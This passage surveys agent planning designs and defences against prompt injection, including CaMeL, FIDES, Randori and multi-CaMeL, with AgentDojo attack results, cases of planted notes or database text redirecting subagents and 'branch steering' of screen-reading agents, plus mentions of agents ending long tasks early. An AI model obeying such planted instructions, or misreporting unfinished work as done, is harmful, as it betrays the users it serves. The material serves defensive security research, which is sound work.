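| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

With the output descriptions, code clearly raised success for Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's gain was within the margin of error. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with direct calls. A model writing a script has to assume the format of results it hasn't seen. If the script reads a field called "owner" but the field is named "team", the script fails, whereas a model that calls the tool directly can see the result and adapt. Whoever documents a tool's output therefore has some influence over whether code works at all. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and built the tasks from only 21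 templates, so the effect's size may differ elsewhere.

In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a comparison of tool interfaces for workplace agents, programmatic calling again used fewer tokens than direct calls at similar quality. Agents with only a shell, the least restrictive interface because it let them run any command, did better and cost less. The paper recommends the shell where a company can isolate the agent, and programmatic calling where security rules restrict the agent to an approved list of tools.

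When an agent runs a script as an action, the script sets the order of its own steps but not the rest of the task. Once the script finishes, the model can continue, change direction or stop too early.

### Code that directs a whole task

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba in which a program written by experts sets the order of the steps and all the branches. The program calls a language model only for bounded jobs such as interpreting an error log. When a server runs out of memory, for example, the code compares memory use with a 90% threshold to select the next diagnostic step, and the model explains the findings.

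The system, called Source Code Agent, met every constraint in 35.56% of the trips on TravelPlanner. ATLAS, a multi-agent system designed for travel planning, reached 18.00% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Source Code Agent may have done better because the programmers had written the benchmark's rules into their code, so Qiu and colleagues gave three other agents the same rules as text and compared all four on 100 trips. Source Code Agent scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5, CodeAct 19.0 and ReAct 17.0. The rules seem to have helped more when software enforced them than when a model read them.

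The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports only 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 trips, but also that 54.44% of the trips met all of these rules, which means about 456 broke at least one. The system's pass rates for whole trips (35.56%, 38.89% and 54.44%) also match whole numbers of trips out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, and could not come from three runs over 1,000 trips. The system may therefore have been tested on different trips from ATLAS.

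Qiu and colleagues also report on Alibaba's own operations. One diagnostic step, a memory dump, freezes a program while copying its memory to a file. The code blocks this step until the server has stopped handling customers. Before the team added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved a memory dump from a server still in use, and afterwards none did. Other changes may have contributed to the drop, but this check directly addresses that mistake.

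Writing the program can also expose choices that nobody has made. Of 53 workflows the company tracked, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of work between a person and a model. The others included contradictory business rules, which the owner had to resolve before anyone could write the code. With a prose plan, the same contradictions could have reached the executor.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue for this division of labour in general. Their example task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model that runs the loop itself may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, but a three-line loop in code visits every page once. Better models make fewer of these errors but still make some, and even rare errors add up over a long task.

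In this design, the program "governs all control flow", but a model can still affect the path. The program may query a model to pick the next stage from options defined in the code, then branch on the answer. For open-ended work such as a search for security flaws, the model chooses each step, up to a maximum number set by the program.

Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop. It completed 86.8% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model without their program reached 72.1%, and the best system reached 80.4%, both with up to 100 steps. The comparison covers only the three kinds of task that the agent targets. The researchers ran only their own system and did not separate the effect of the coded loop from the rest of their design.

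### Inside a dynamic workflow

Experts write Alibaba's programs in advance, whereas in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can write the program itself for the task at hand. Anthropic released this feature, called dynamic workflows, in May 2026. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three problems that occur when Claude plans and executes a long task in one context. It may declare the work done too early, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own results when it checks them. It gradually loses track of the original goal, especially when the system summarises a long context and leaves out a constraint.

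To start a workflow, the user describes a task and Claude writes a JavaScript program for it. A runtime executes the program in the background, isolated from the conversation. The Anthropic documentation describes three main functions: agent() starts one subagent with a prompt, pipeline() runs a subagent for each item in a list, and parallel() runs several tasks at once and waits for all of them. The script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, and Claude's context receives only the final answer. Because the script controls the loop, a loop over 50 items reaches the last one even if a model would have stopped early.

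A script can't easily branch on a paragraph of prose, so it can require a subagent to return data that fits a schema, such as one with a severity field that allows only three values. If the output still doesn't fit after five attempts, the call fails. As with tool calls, the schema doesn't check whether the values are correct.

The runtime raises an error if the script calls the clock or the random-number generator, because their values could change the prompts when a user stops a workflow and relaunches it. On a relaunch, the runtime replays the script from the beginning and returns the saved result of every finished subagent until it reaches one whose prompt has changed. It then runs that subagent and all later ones again. If the script wrote the current time into its prompts, every prompt would differ on every run and the runtime could not reuse any saved results. A script that needs the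 date receives it as an input. Blocking the clock and random numbers makes the script repeat the same calls, but a subagent that runs again may still give a different answer.

Relaunching can also repeat actions. Suppose a script starts subagents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails. The relaunch reuses A's result but runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. If all four only read files, this wastes some tokens. If D tells the team which previews are gone, the team gets the message twice. A stalled subagent also restarts from its original prompt with no record of its first attempt, but the files it changed stay changed. The script's author therefore has to choose steps that are safe to repeat, or have each subagent first check whether the work is already done.

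Anthropic's main example of a large workflow is the conversion of Bun, software for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, a developer had hundreds of subagents translate the files and two agents review each one. Eleven days after the first change, the new version had about 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. It was not yet in production when Anthropic published this, and nobody has reported how the same project would have gone without a workflow. Anthropic warns that workflows can use substantially more tokens than an ordinary session.

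### Where the choices go

The runtime has no discretion. Given the script, its inputs and the results so far, only one next step is possible. If a script calls a model m times, call i has kᵢ possible answers that lead to different outcomes, and no answer affects whether another call takes place, then the script allows

N = k₁ · k₂ · … · kₘ

courses of action, and the discretion is log₂ k₁ + … + log₂ kₘ bits. A script without model calls allows one course. The choices that a prose plan would have left to the executor haven't disappeared, though, because somebody or something else has made them.

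When a plan is executable code, whoever writes the script makes most of the choices that would otherwise fall to the executor. If Claude writes a script from the request "remove the old previews", it has to decide what "old" means, just as an executor would, but it decides earlier and in a form that a person can read before the script runs. A script written before any agent has read outside text can also protect against malicious instructions hidden in that text.

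The people who wrote the library functions that the script calls have already made some of the choices. A function that returns the number of days since a preview was last used may or may not count the hosting company's automatic checks as use. A function called `archive` might keep the data forever or delete it after ninety days. These decisions affect every script that calls the functions, and the people writing those scripts may never have looked at them.

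The rest go to the models that the script calls. In patterns that Anthropic recommends, one subagent classifies a task and the script follows a different path for each answer, or subagents keep searching until they find nothing new. The script contains the branches, but a model's answer selects one. A schema limits a subagent's answers but not its actions. A subagent with a deletion tool could answer "no" when asked whether anyone needs p1 and also delete p1. The formula therefore holds only if the model's answer is its only effect, as in Alibaba's diagnostic workflows, where the model only makes suggestions.

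### The clean-up as a loop

For the web shop, the whole plan could be four lines of Python:

```
for d in list_deployments(kind="preview"):
    if d.owner == "shop team":
        if d.days_unused > 30:
            archive(d)
```

The loop settles all four open choices. "Old" means unused for over thirty days, the other team's preview is out of scope, the script archives instead of deleting, and it goes ahead without asking. It archives p1 and p2 and leaves everything else alone, so the executor has only one possible course of action, or zero bits of choice.

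The loop can't take account of anything that isn't in the data, such as a note that a client wants to see p1 on Friday. The planner could therefore replace the last line with a question to a model:

```
            if ask_model("Could anyone still need this?", d.notes) == "no":
                archive(d)
```

If the function accepts only "yes" or "no", the model can have the script archive both previews, only p1, only p2 or neither. The graph of tool calls also left four options, or 2 bits, but the two plans differ in risk.

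| Plan | Courses | Bits | Worst permitted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of tool calls | 4 | 2 | Permanent deletion of p1 to p5, including another team's preview and two still in use |
| Loop | 1 | 0 | Archiving of p1 and p2 |
| Loop with a yes-or-no question | 4 | 2 | Archiving of p1 and p2 although somebody needs them |

Because the count ignores the stakes, it helps to record the largest loss among the courses as well:

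W(π, s) = the maximum of loss(c) over all courses c in C(π, s).

Suppose the owners turn out to need all five previews, and that rebuilding a deleted preview takes three hours while restoring an archived one takes five minutes. In the worst case, the graph then leads to fifteen hours of work and the loop with a question leads to ten minutes. Even in the graph's best case, which deletes only p1 and p2, rebuilding takes six hours.

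Where the script asks its question matters as much as the choice of archiving. The script asks the model only about previews that have already passed both conditions, so the model's answer can keep a preview from being archived but can't add one to the list. If the script instead asked the model which of the ten deployments to archive and then archived whatever it named, the model could select any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, some of which would take the live shop offline.

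A dynamic workflow would involve more discretion than these few lines suggest. The functions Anthropic documents for its scripts start subagents or report progress, and none archives a deployment. The script would need one subagent to list the deployments and another to archive each preview it selected. It would still determine which previews qualify, but only if the listing is accurate and each subagent does nothing beyond its instruction.

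### Turning repeated behaviour into code

To write a loop like this, someone must already know the right procedure. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for network operations at Microsoft Azure that derives procedures from what its agents do. When a new kind of fault occurs, an agent investigates freely but waits for a person's approval before changing anything. If it succeeds, software extracts from the record the sequence of tool calls and the conditions on which the agent branched, and replaces specifics such as device names with parameters.

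This template can become a hybrid workflow, with fixed steps and a model that only interprets or classifies. By default, this requires at least ten successful runs, no safety violations, and the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs. After at least fifty successful hybrid runs, a rule can replace the remaining model calls if the model has classified cases consistently at least 99% of the time. A person also reviews the final logic. The finished workflow runs in milliseconds without a model.

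Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by fixed workflows rose from zero to about 45%. Hybrid workflows handled another 30%, and agents handled the remaining 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik presents these as observations from one organisation, not as a controlled comparison, so cheaper models or easier incidents could account for part of the saving.

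The process turns an executor's habit into a plan. Once software has copied an agent's usual steps into a script, the choice belongs to whoever approved the promotion, not the agent. The tests mostly reward consistency, even when the agent makes the same mistake each time. If it always removed the other team's preview along with the shop's own and nobody recorded this as a violation, the mistake would count towards promotion and then become a permanent part of the script.

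A short record of clean runs is also weak evidence of safety. An agent that broke a rule in a quarter of its runs, independently each time, would still complete ten clean runs in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If it broke a rule in one run in twenty, it would complete fifty in a row about 8% of the time. A system that handles tens of thousands of incidents a month will try out many candidate workflows, and some unsafe ones will probably pass. Malik addresses this by monitoring promoted workflows and automatically returning them to the earlier stage if they fail.

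### When the code is wrong

Malik reports a case in which a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed workflow could no longer read it. The system switched back to a hybrid version, in which a model could read the new format, and restored the fixed workflow after a series of clean runs. It could recover because the failure was visible. But if the web shop's hosting company began to count its own hourly checks as visits, the loop would run without errors and never find another unused preview.

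Alibaba's programs try to make such failures visible by stopping at a named step when an assumption doesn't hold. If a crash report points to a file the system can't find, the program passes the case to a person instead of asking the model to guess who is responsible. When Qiu and colleagues removed one of these checks, the program analysed an empty file and reported a memory leak the model had invented.

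A wrong condition is harder to catch because the program runs normally. Suppose a developer created p8 yesterday and nobody has opened it, so the hosting company has no date for its last use. If the missing date is filled in with 1 January 1970, as some systems do, the loop will calculate that p8 has been unused for more than fifty years and archive it. A model reading the list might notice that a preview created yesterday can't have been idle since 1970, but the interpreter only compares the number of idle days with thirty. Qi and colleagues make this objection to plans that a model writes in full before execution: "A wrong or incomplete plan is executed faithfully". It applies equally to a workflow script that Claude has written.

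Failures can also go unnoticed when a plan runs as code. When a subagent inside pipeline() fails, the runtime substitutes an empty value and continues. Anthropic's example script then removes the empty values from the results. Unless the script counts the results, a security review of 50 files could therefore end with a report on 49 and no sign that one is missing. Anthropic's built-in research workflow handles a similar problem by marking claims it couldn't check as unverified.

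Reading the script before it runs would catch many of these mistakes, and short scripts make this practical. Three of the Alibaba workflows have between 87 and 332 lines. Even a short script can be hard to check, though. A program with ten independent yes-or-no branches has 1,024 possible paths, and a reviewer may not think of the one that matters. A workflow script also contains prose prompts for its subagents, and a prompt such as "archive the old ones" is as ambiguous there as it would be in a prose plan. The output of a workflow can also be far too long for a person to read. The new version of Bun amounts to about 68,000 lines of code a day, so confidence in it depends on the tests and the reviewing agents.

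The author can reduce how much code needs careful review by putting the dangerous action behind one short function, much as Alibaba's engineers did with the memory dump. If the web shop's archive function contains the ownership check suggested for the graph, and the script's credentials allow no other way to take a deployment down, a reviewer can confirm that p3 is safe by reading only that function, however long the program is.

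## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

An ownership check inside the archive function protects p3 from a badly written script. It gives less protection against someone who writes text for an agent to find. Suppose anyone who opens one of the web shop's previews can leave a note on it, and the executor reads these notes to learn which previews people still need. A stranger could write a note that looks like an instruction from the team, and the executor might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

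Prompt injection is possible because the executor's context contains both the team's instructions and the stranger's note, and the note can influence any choice the plan leaves open. The stranger then gains the discretion the planner left to the executor. If the plan is only advisory, the stranger may gain even more, up to everything the executor's permissions allow.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, compare the available defences. Training a model to ignore planted instructions, or filtering them out, makes attacks harder but guarantees nothing. Developers can also ask users to confirm sensitive actions, but tired users may approve unsafe ones. The paper favours designing the surrounding software so that planted text can't do serious harm even if the model obeys it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that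 general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so their designs deliberately give up some abilities.

### Fixing the actions but not their arguments

In the plan-then-execute design, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data and can't add others later. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such agents, treats the plan as unchangeable from that point on.

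In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that sends an e-mail to John's address. Planted text in a calendar entry can't add another call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both. It can still change the body of the e-mail, which the model writes after reading the calendar.

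How much protection a fixed plan gives depends on the tools it includes. An assistant whose plan only allows finding and moving files can't send an e-mail, but planted text could still lead it to move private files to a public drive.

Plan-then-execute protects what computer security calls control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this for agents as the property that execution stays within a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The property covers which tools run and in what order, but not data flow, the movement of values from one call to the next. Untrusted text can therefore still influence the arguments that a graph of tool calls leaves to be filled in at run time.

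### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), protects both control flow and data flow. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a privileged model, which plans but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads that data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program, and an interpreter enforces rules about the data the program handles.

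Suppose a developer at the web shop asks the agent to send p1's visitor log to the client contact named in its notes. The planner receives this request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes something like this:

```
notes = read_notes("p1")
contact = quarantined_model("Find the client's e-mail address", notes, EmailAddress)
log = read_visitor_log("p1")
send_email(to=contact, attachment=log)
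```

The planner has not seen the notes, so nothing in them can have influenced the program. The interpreter now runs the first line and stores the notes with a label recording their source.

In the second line, the quarantined model reads the notes and has to return an e-mail address. If a stranger has planted an instruction in the notes to delete the live shop, it will fail, because the model has no tool for deleting anything and the program contains no deletion. The stranger might still get the model to return a false address, so the interpreter labels `contact` as derived from the notes. The third line fetches the log, which carries a label listing who may read it, here the team and the client's staff.

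Before running the last line, the interpreter runs a policy function that a developer wrote in advance for `send_email`. If the policy requires every recipient to have permission to read the attachment, it allows the client's address and blocks the stranger's. Ordinary software makes this check, so the wording of the note does not affect it.

The yes-or-no question in the archiving loop already limited a third party in a similar way. If the task is to archive unused previews, the design determines how much a stranger who can write notes on p1 can change:

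| Design | What the note can affect | Possible results | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that picks one action at a time | Anything its credentials allow | 59,049 | nearly 16 |
| Fixed archive call, with a model choosing the targets after reading all notes | Which of the ten deployments it archives | 1,024 | 10 |
| Loop that asks a quarantined model about each unused preview separately | Whether the loop archives p1 | 2 | 1 |
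| Loop that reads no notes | Nothing | 1 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits, since a model may ignore the note. In the third design, a separate call without access to p1's notes answers the question about p2, so the note on p1 can't affect p2.

### Task success and security on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in an office workspace, a bank account, a Slack chat and a travel service. The testers plant instructions in the data the agent reads and count how often it carries them out. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks with comparable task performance. Other groups that ran CaMeL's code also found it very secure, but they measured a much larger drop in completed tasks.

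In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched off and on.

| Model | Policies | Tasks solved without an attack | Successful attacks, of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

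The success rates have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points either way, but the policies had much the same effect with both models. The policies cut the number of solved tasks almost in half and stopped attacks that had succeeded in only five of 622 runs.

With the policies off, the agent still commits to a program before it reads anything, and that was enough to stop most attacks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or a file that a program for the user's task would never include. Only the other 47 really tested the labels and policies. The policies may matter more against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

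*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that when CaMeL was run on all of AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%). The rival defence, which still picks one action at a time, solved 59 tasks, but some attacks on it succeeded. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test setup, which may have reduced the number of tasks it solved.

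For comparison, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested undefended agents on the same 97 tasks without attacks. GPT-4.1 solved 75.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 88.7%. The banking reruns used different models, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much CaMeL lowers the share of tasks solved.

Undefended models also differ greatly in how often attacks succeed. On a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, since in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model examined. If no attack in a benchmark works on an undefended model, the benchmark can't show whether a defence helps that model.

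### Subagents that trust their parent

A subagent treats the prompt from its parent as a trusted request. In CaMeL, the parent's program can insert a value from a database into that prompt, and the subagent's planner will read the value as part of its instructions. Untrusted text can therefore influence a subagent's plan even when every agent in the system runs CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that had to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database changed the program of the subagent that sent messages, which then also sent the data to an outsider. The programs of the agent in charge and the agent that read the database did not change.

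The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each subagent call two separate inputs: an instruction, which the subagent's planner reads, and a set of variables, whose contents the planner never sees. The interpreter rejects an instruction if any part of it came from a tool's output. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, multi-CaMeL let no attacks through, while ordinary CaMeL let through 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all via the subagent's instructions.

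On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate inputs lowered success by another 3.2 points on average. All these tests ran without policies, since any particular set would have been arbitrary. Policies like those in the banking reruns would probably have lowered success further.

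### Letting the planner see trusted results

CaMeL's planner writes its program without seeing any tool results, even harmless ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, whose planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in ReAct, and does see results from trusted sources. Software replaces untrusted results with variable names, which the planner can pass to later calls without reading the contents.

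FIDES also labels data with the people who may read it. If a value combines x and y, its permitted readers are

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Ben and Chloe may read the visitor log, and Ben, Chloe and Dan may read the notes, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Chloe. Another example policy allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of tool or its arguments.

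That policy would block many useful tasks, so Costa and colleagues let policies depend on how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model gives a third party at most one bit of influence, whereas free text has no such limit. A team could therefore let a yes-or-no answer about p1 determine whether to archive it, without letting free text from the notes determine which deployments to archive.

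With policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 model. Without policies, practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, also writes a program before it reads real data, but the program can make exceptions by endorsing particular untrusted values, which means accepting them for a sensitive use. With GPT-5.2, Randori solved 75% of the banking tasks while enforcing its rules, about as many as CaMeL solved with its policies off. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Removing the option to endorse values lowered the share of tasks solved from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

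The same study found errors in CaMeL's tracking. For instance, CaMeL labels a variable as secret only if the branch that changes it runs, so an unchanged variable can reveal which branch ran, and with it the secret. CaMeL also rewrites a failed program using error messages that may depend on untrusted data. It censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues instead wrote their interpreter in a language that supports computer-checked proofs, and proved that it tracks labels correctly.

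A checker can find some policy violations by reading the planner's program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes one that covers 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. Blocking a program before it starts avoids leaving a task half finished, which can happen when the interpreter blocks a call after earlier ones have run.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, even though each click depends on what is on the screen. The planner writes one program with branches for all the situations it can foresee. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another model compares the description with an expected condition, such as a visible cookie banner. The interpreter then follows the matching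 branch.

These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for the AgentDojo programs. Roughly half of each program was fallback code that did not run.

The researchers report that the method retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. This figure is for 109 tasks assigned to Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently those it had solved without the defence, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt solved 28.4%. They also report a 19% improvement for a small model, from 24.4% of tasks to 29.0%, but the higher figure is based on three attempts per task. With one attempt, counted the same way, the defended agent solved 22.0%, slightly less than the undefended model. Repeated attempts are also unsuitable for a task like the web shop's clean-up, where a failed attempt may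 already have deleted something.

The program used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

Misleading content on the screen can still make the quarantined model report something false, and the interpreter then takes the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose only among actions that the planner wrote, but some of those may be harmful in the wrong situation. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both checks. Policies like CaMeL's are hard to apply here because a click at given coordinates could log the user in or delete a file.

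*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a method that lets the agent see part of the screen. Software replaces untrusted regions of a web page with labelled placeholders, and a quarantined model answers questions about the hidden regions with yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. The protection depends on which regions the site's owner or a language model decides to treat as untrusted.

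### Tasks, policies and false values

Some tasks don't allow an agent to fix its actions in advance. Let D be the set of states in which the agent might find the world, and S(d) the set of sequences of tool calls that solve the task in state d. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works in every state. "Send the team the list of previews" is data independent, because the same two calls work whatever the list contains. "Archive the unused previews" isn't, but a planner can foresee the possible cases and write a loop. A planner can't do this for "do what the notes on p1 ask", because the notes contain the actions.

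One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, its planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The program was complete before the agent read the file, but the file's author still controlled what the program did, and an attack succeeded. With eleven banking tools and a file of five instructions, such a program allows 11⁵ = 161,051 sequences of calls, before counting their arguments. A program protects against prompt injection only to the extent that it limits the calls and arguments that untrusted text can select.

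Policies can restrict the choice further, but someone has to write them for each tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They work for a security vendor and base this on experience with other software, not on measurements. A strict policy also blocks legitimate requests. If `send_email` accepted only addresses the user had typed, the developer could not send p1's log to the client named in the notes, even if the note was genuine.

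A looser policy would allow the log to be sent, but it couldn't ensure that the address is the right one. Suppose the client has two employees who may both read the log, and someone has entered the wrong employee's address in the notes. The interpreter would still send the e-mail, because the address has the right format and belongs to a permitted reader, and labels record where a value came from but not whether it is correct.

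Both of Randori's failures were of this kind. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaced the file with a false bill. The planner endorsed the file's contents because the task required it. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked both the false bill and the real one. Garby and colleagues note that similar cases arose in the evaluations of CaMeL, FIDES and another system, and conclude that they reflect a limit of tracking information rather than a flaw in any single design.

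CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which may be wrong if the user has pasted in text from elsewhere. It does not correct the planner's mistakes, such as misinterpreting "old", and the interpreter will act on them unless a policy forbids the call.

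## Plans as learned embeddings

A subgoal embedding is a plan in the form of a vector, such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07), that one neural network has learned to produce and another has learned to act on. If a planner misinterprets "old", a person can find the mistake by reading a program it wrote, but not by reading a vector.

The vector gets its meaning only from training. Suppose a robot arm faces two cubes. During training, the planner outputs a certain vector when the arm should lift the left cube, and the executor earns a reward for lifting that cube. Eventually the vector works as an instruction to lift the left cube. A different executor could respond to the vector in any way, and further training could change how this one responds. But the word "archive" had a meaning before anybody built the web shop's agent, so the team can switch to another model and keep the plan.

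### Goals as directions and as states

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In 1993, Dayan and Hinton proposed a "feudal" arrangement. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that managers set subgoals without specifying how to reach them, and workers learn to do so.

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to neural networks that play video games. Their planner, the Manager, converts the screen into a list of numbers that represents the state of the game. It then outputs a goal, which is a direction in which those numbers should change. The executor, the Worker, chooses the moves. At time t it earns the following reward for pursuing its goals:

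r(t) = (1/c) · Σ cos(s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i)), summed over i = 1, …, c,

where s is the state, g is the goal and c is the number of steps the Manager plans ahead, which was ten in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the state has moved exactly in the goal's direction, 0 if it has moved at a right angle to it and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. If the state consisted of two numbers, the goal was (1, 0) and the state moved by (3, 4), the cosine would be 0.6.

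The Worker maximises the game's reward plus α times the reward for pursuing goals, whereas Dayan and Hinton had wanted to hide the game's reward from the workers. If α is small, the Worker does better by abandoning a goal whenever it can score more points elsewhere, so the choice of α determines how control is divided between the planner and the executor.

The network's design also prevents the Worker from ignoring the goal. The Worker scores each action by multiplying the goal, compressed to 16 numbers, by numbers of its own, and it adds no term that doesn't depend on the goal. Its choice can therefore be independent of the goal only if it gives every action the same probability. This guarantees that the goal has some influence, but the Worker could still respond to it by moving in the wrong direction.

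Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the Manager to learn which directions led to high scores, without corrections from the Worker. They did not train both networks as one because the goals would then have become internal variables without a meaning of their own.

HIRO (2018) used desired states as goals, which gave the goals a more obvious meaning. If the state consists of coordinates, a person can read such a goal. Using states as goals becomes impractical when the state is a camera image, because the planner would have to produce a whole target image. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) looked for a compressed goal that still lets the planner get nearly everything it might need from the executor.

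### How much a set of goals can lose

Nachum and colleagues treat a goal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior". They write Ψ(s, g) for the behaviour that goal g triggers in state s. The planner can choose only among the behaviours that some goal triggers. If no vector makes the arm lift an egg gently, the planner can't have the egg lifted gently, however good its judgement. The loss from this restriction is

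SubOpt(Ψ) = the maximum over all states s of V*(s) − V_hier(s),

where V*(s) is the reward that the best possible behaviour can expect from state s onwards, and V_hier(s) is what the best planner can expect if it has to work through Ψ. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since no single state may attain it.)

In the simplest case, the planner sets a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and every action, some goal makes the executor do something with nearly the same consequences. "Nearly" means that the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε. Then

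SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · R_max · ε,

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and γ, a number below 1, determines how much future rewards count. If goals can reproduce the effect of every action exactly, ε is zero and the planner loses nothing.

The bound is loose when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, total rewards lie between −100 and 100, so no planner can lose more than 200. An ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 198, barely below that maximum, while an ε of 0.001 gives 19.8, about a tenth of the range. Nachum and colleagues prove a similar bound for goals that last several steps and use it to derive a training objective for the compressed goals.

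The result assumes that rewards depend only on the state, that the planner is optimal and that the executor solves its own training problem perfectly. The condition must also hold in every state and for every behaviour, but training used samples of recorded experience. In simulated navigation tasks, the learned goals worked better than those of earlier methods. The bound covers what a planner could achieve with a perfect executor, but not how closely a real executor follows the planner's goals.

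### From a language model to a robot arm

Large language models can plan in words, but most robot controllers need input they can act on many times a second. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024) connects the two with a method called Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB). Its planner is LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, and its executor is an existing robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a goal into movements.

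The researchers added one new token to the planner's vocabulary. A request and its response then go through the following steps:

1. The user asks for something, for example to move the block nearest a corner to a block of a similar colour.
2. The planner may first describe the action in words, such as moving the blue cube to the blue moon, and then outputs the new token.
3. The software takes the planner's internal representation of that token, a long vector, and a learned linear layer converts it into the vector that the executor expects.
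4. The executor combines this vector with the latest observation at each step and chooses a movement.

In one set of experiments, the planner ran once every 40 steps, and the executor acted on the most recent vector in between. Running the planner more often made no significant difference there.

Training combines three objectives. The executor's movements should match recorded demonstrations, the planner should produce the right text and token, and the vector should stay close to a representation of the written instruction from CLIP, a model that relates text to images. The researchers found the third objective necessary to keep the planner's vectors usable by the executor. It also keeps LCB's vector partly tied to language. The researchers trained only the planner at first, because the initial mismatch between the two networks would have made training unstable.

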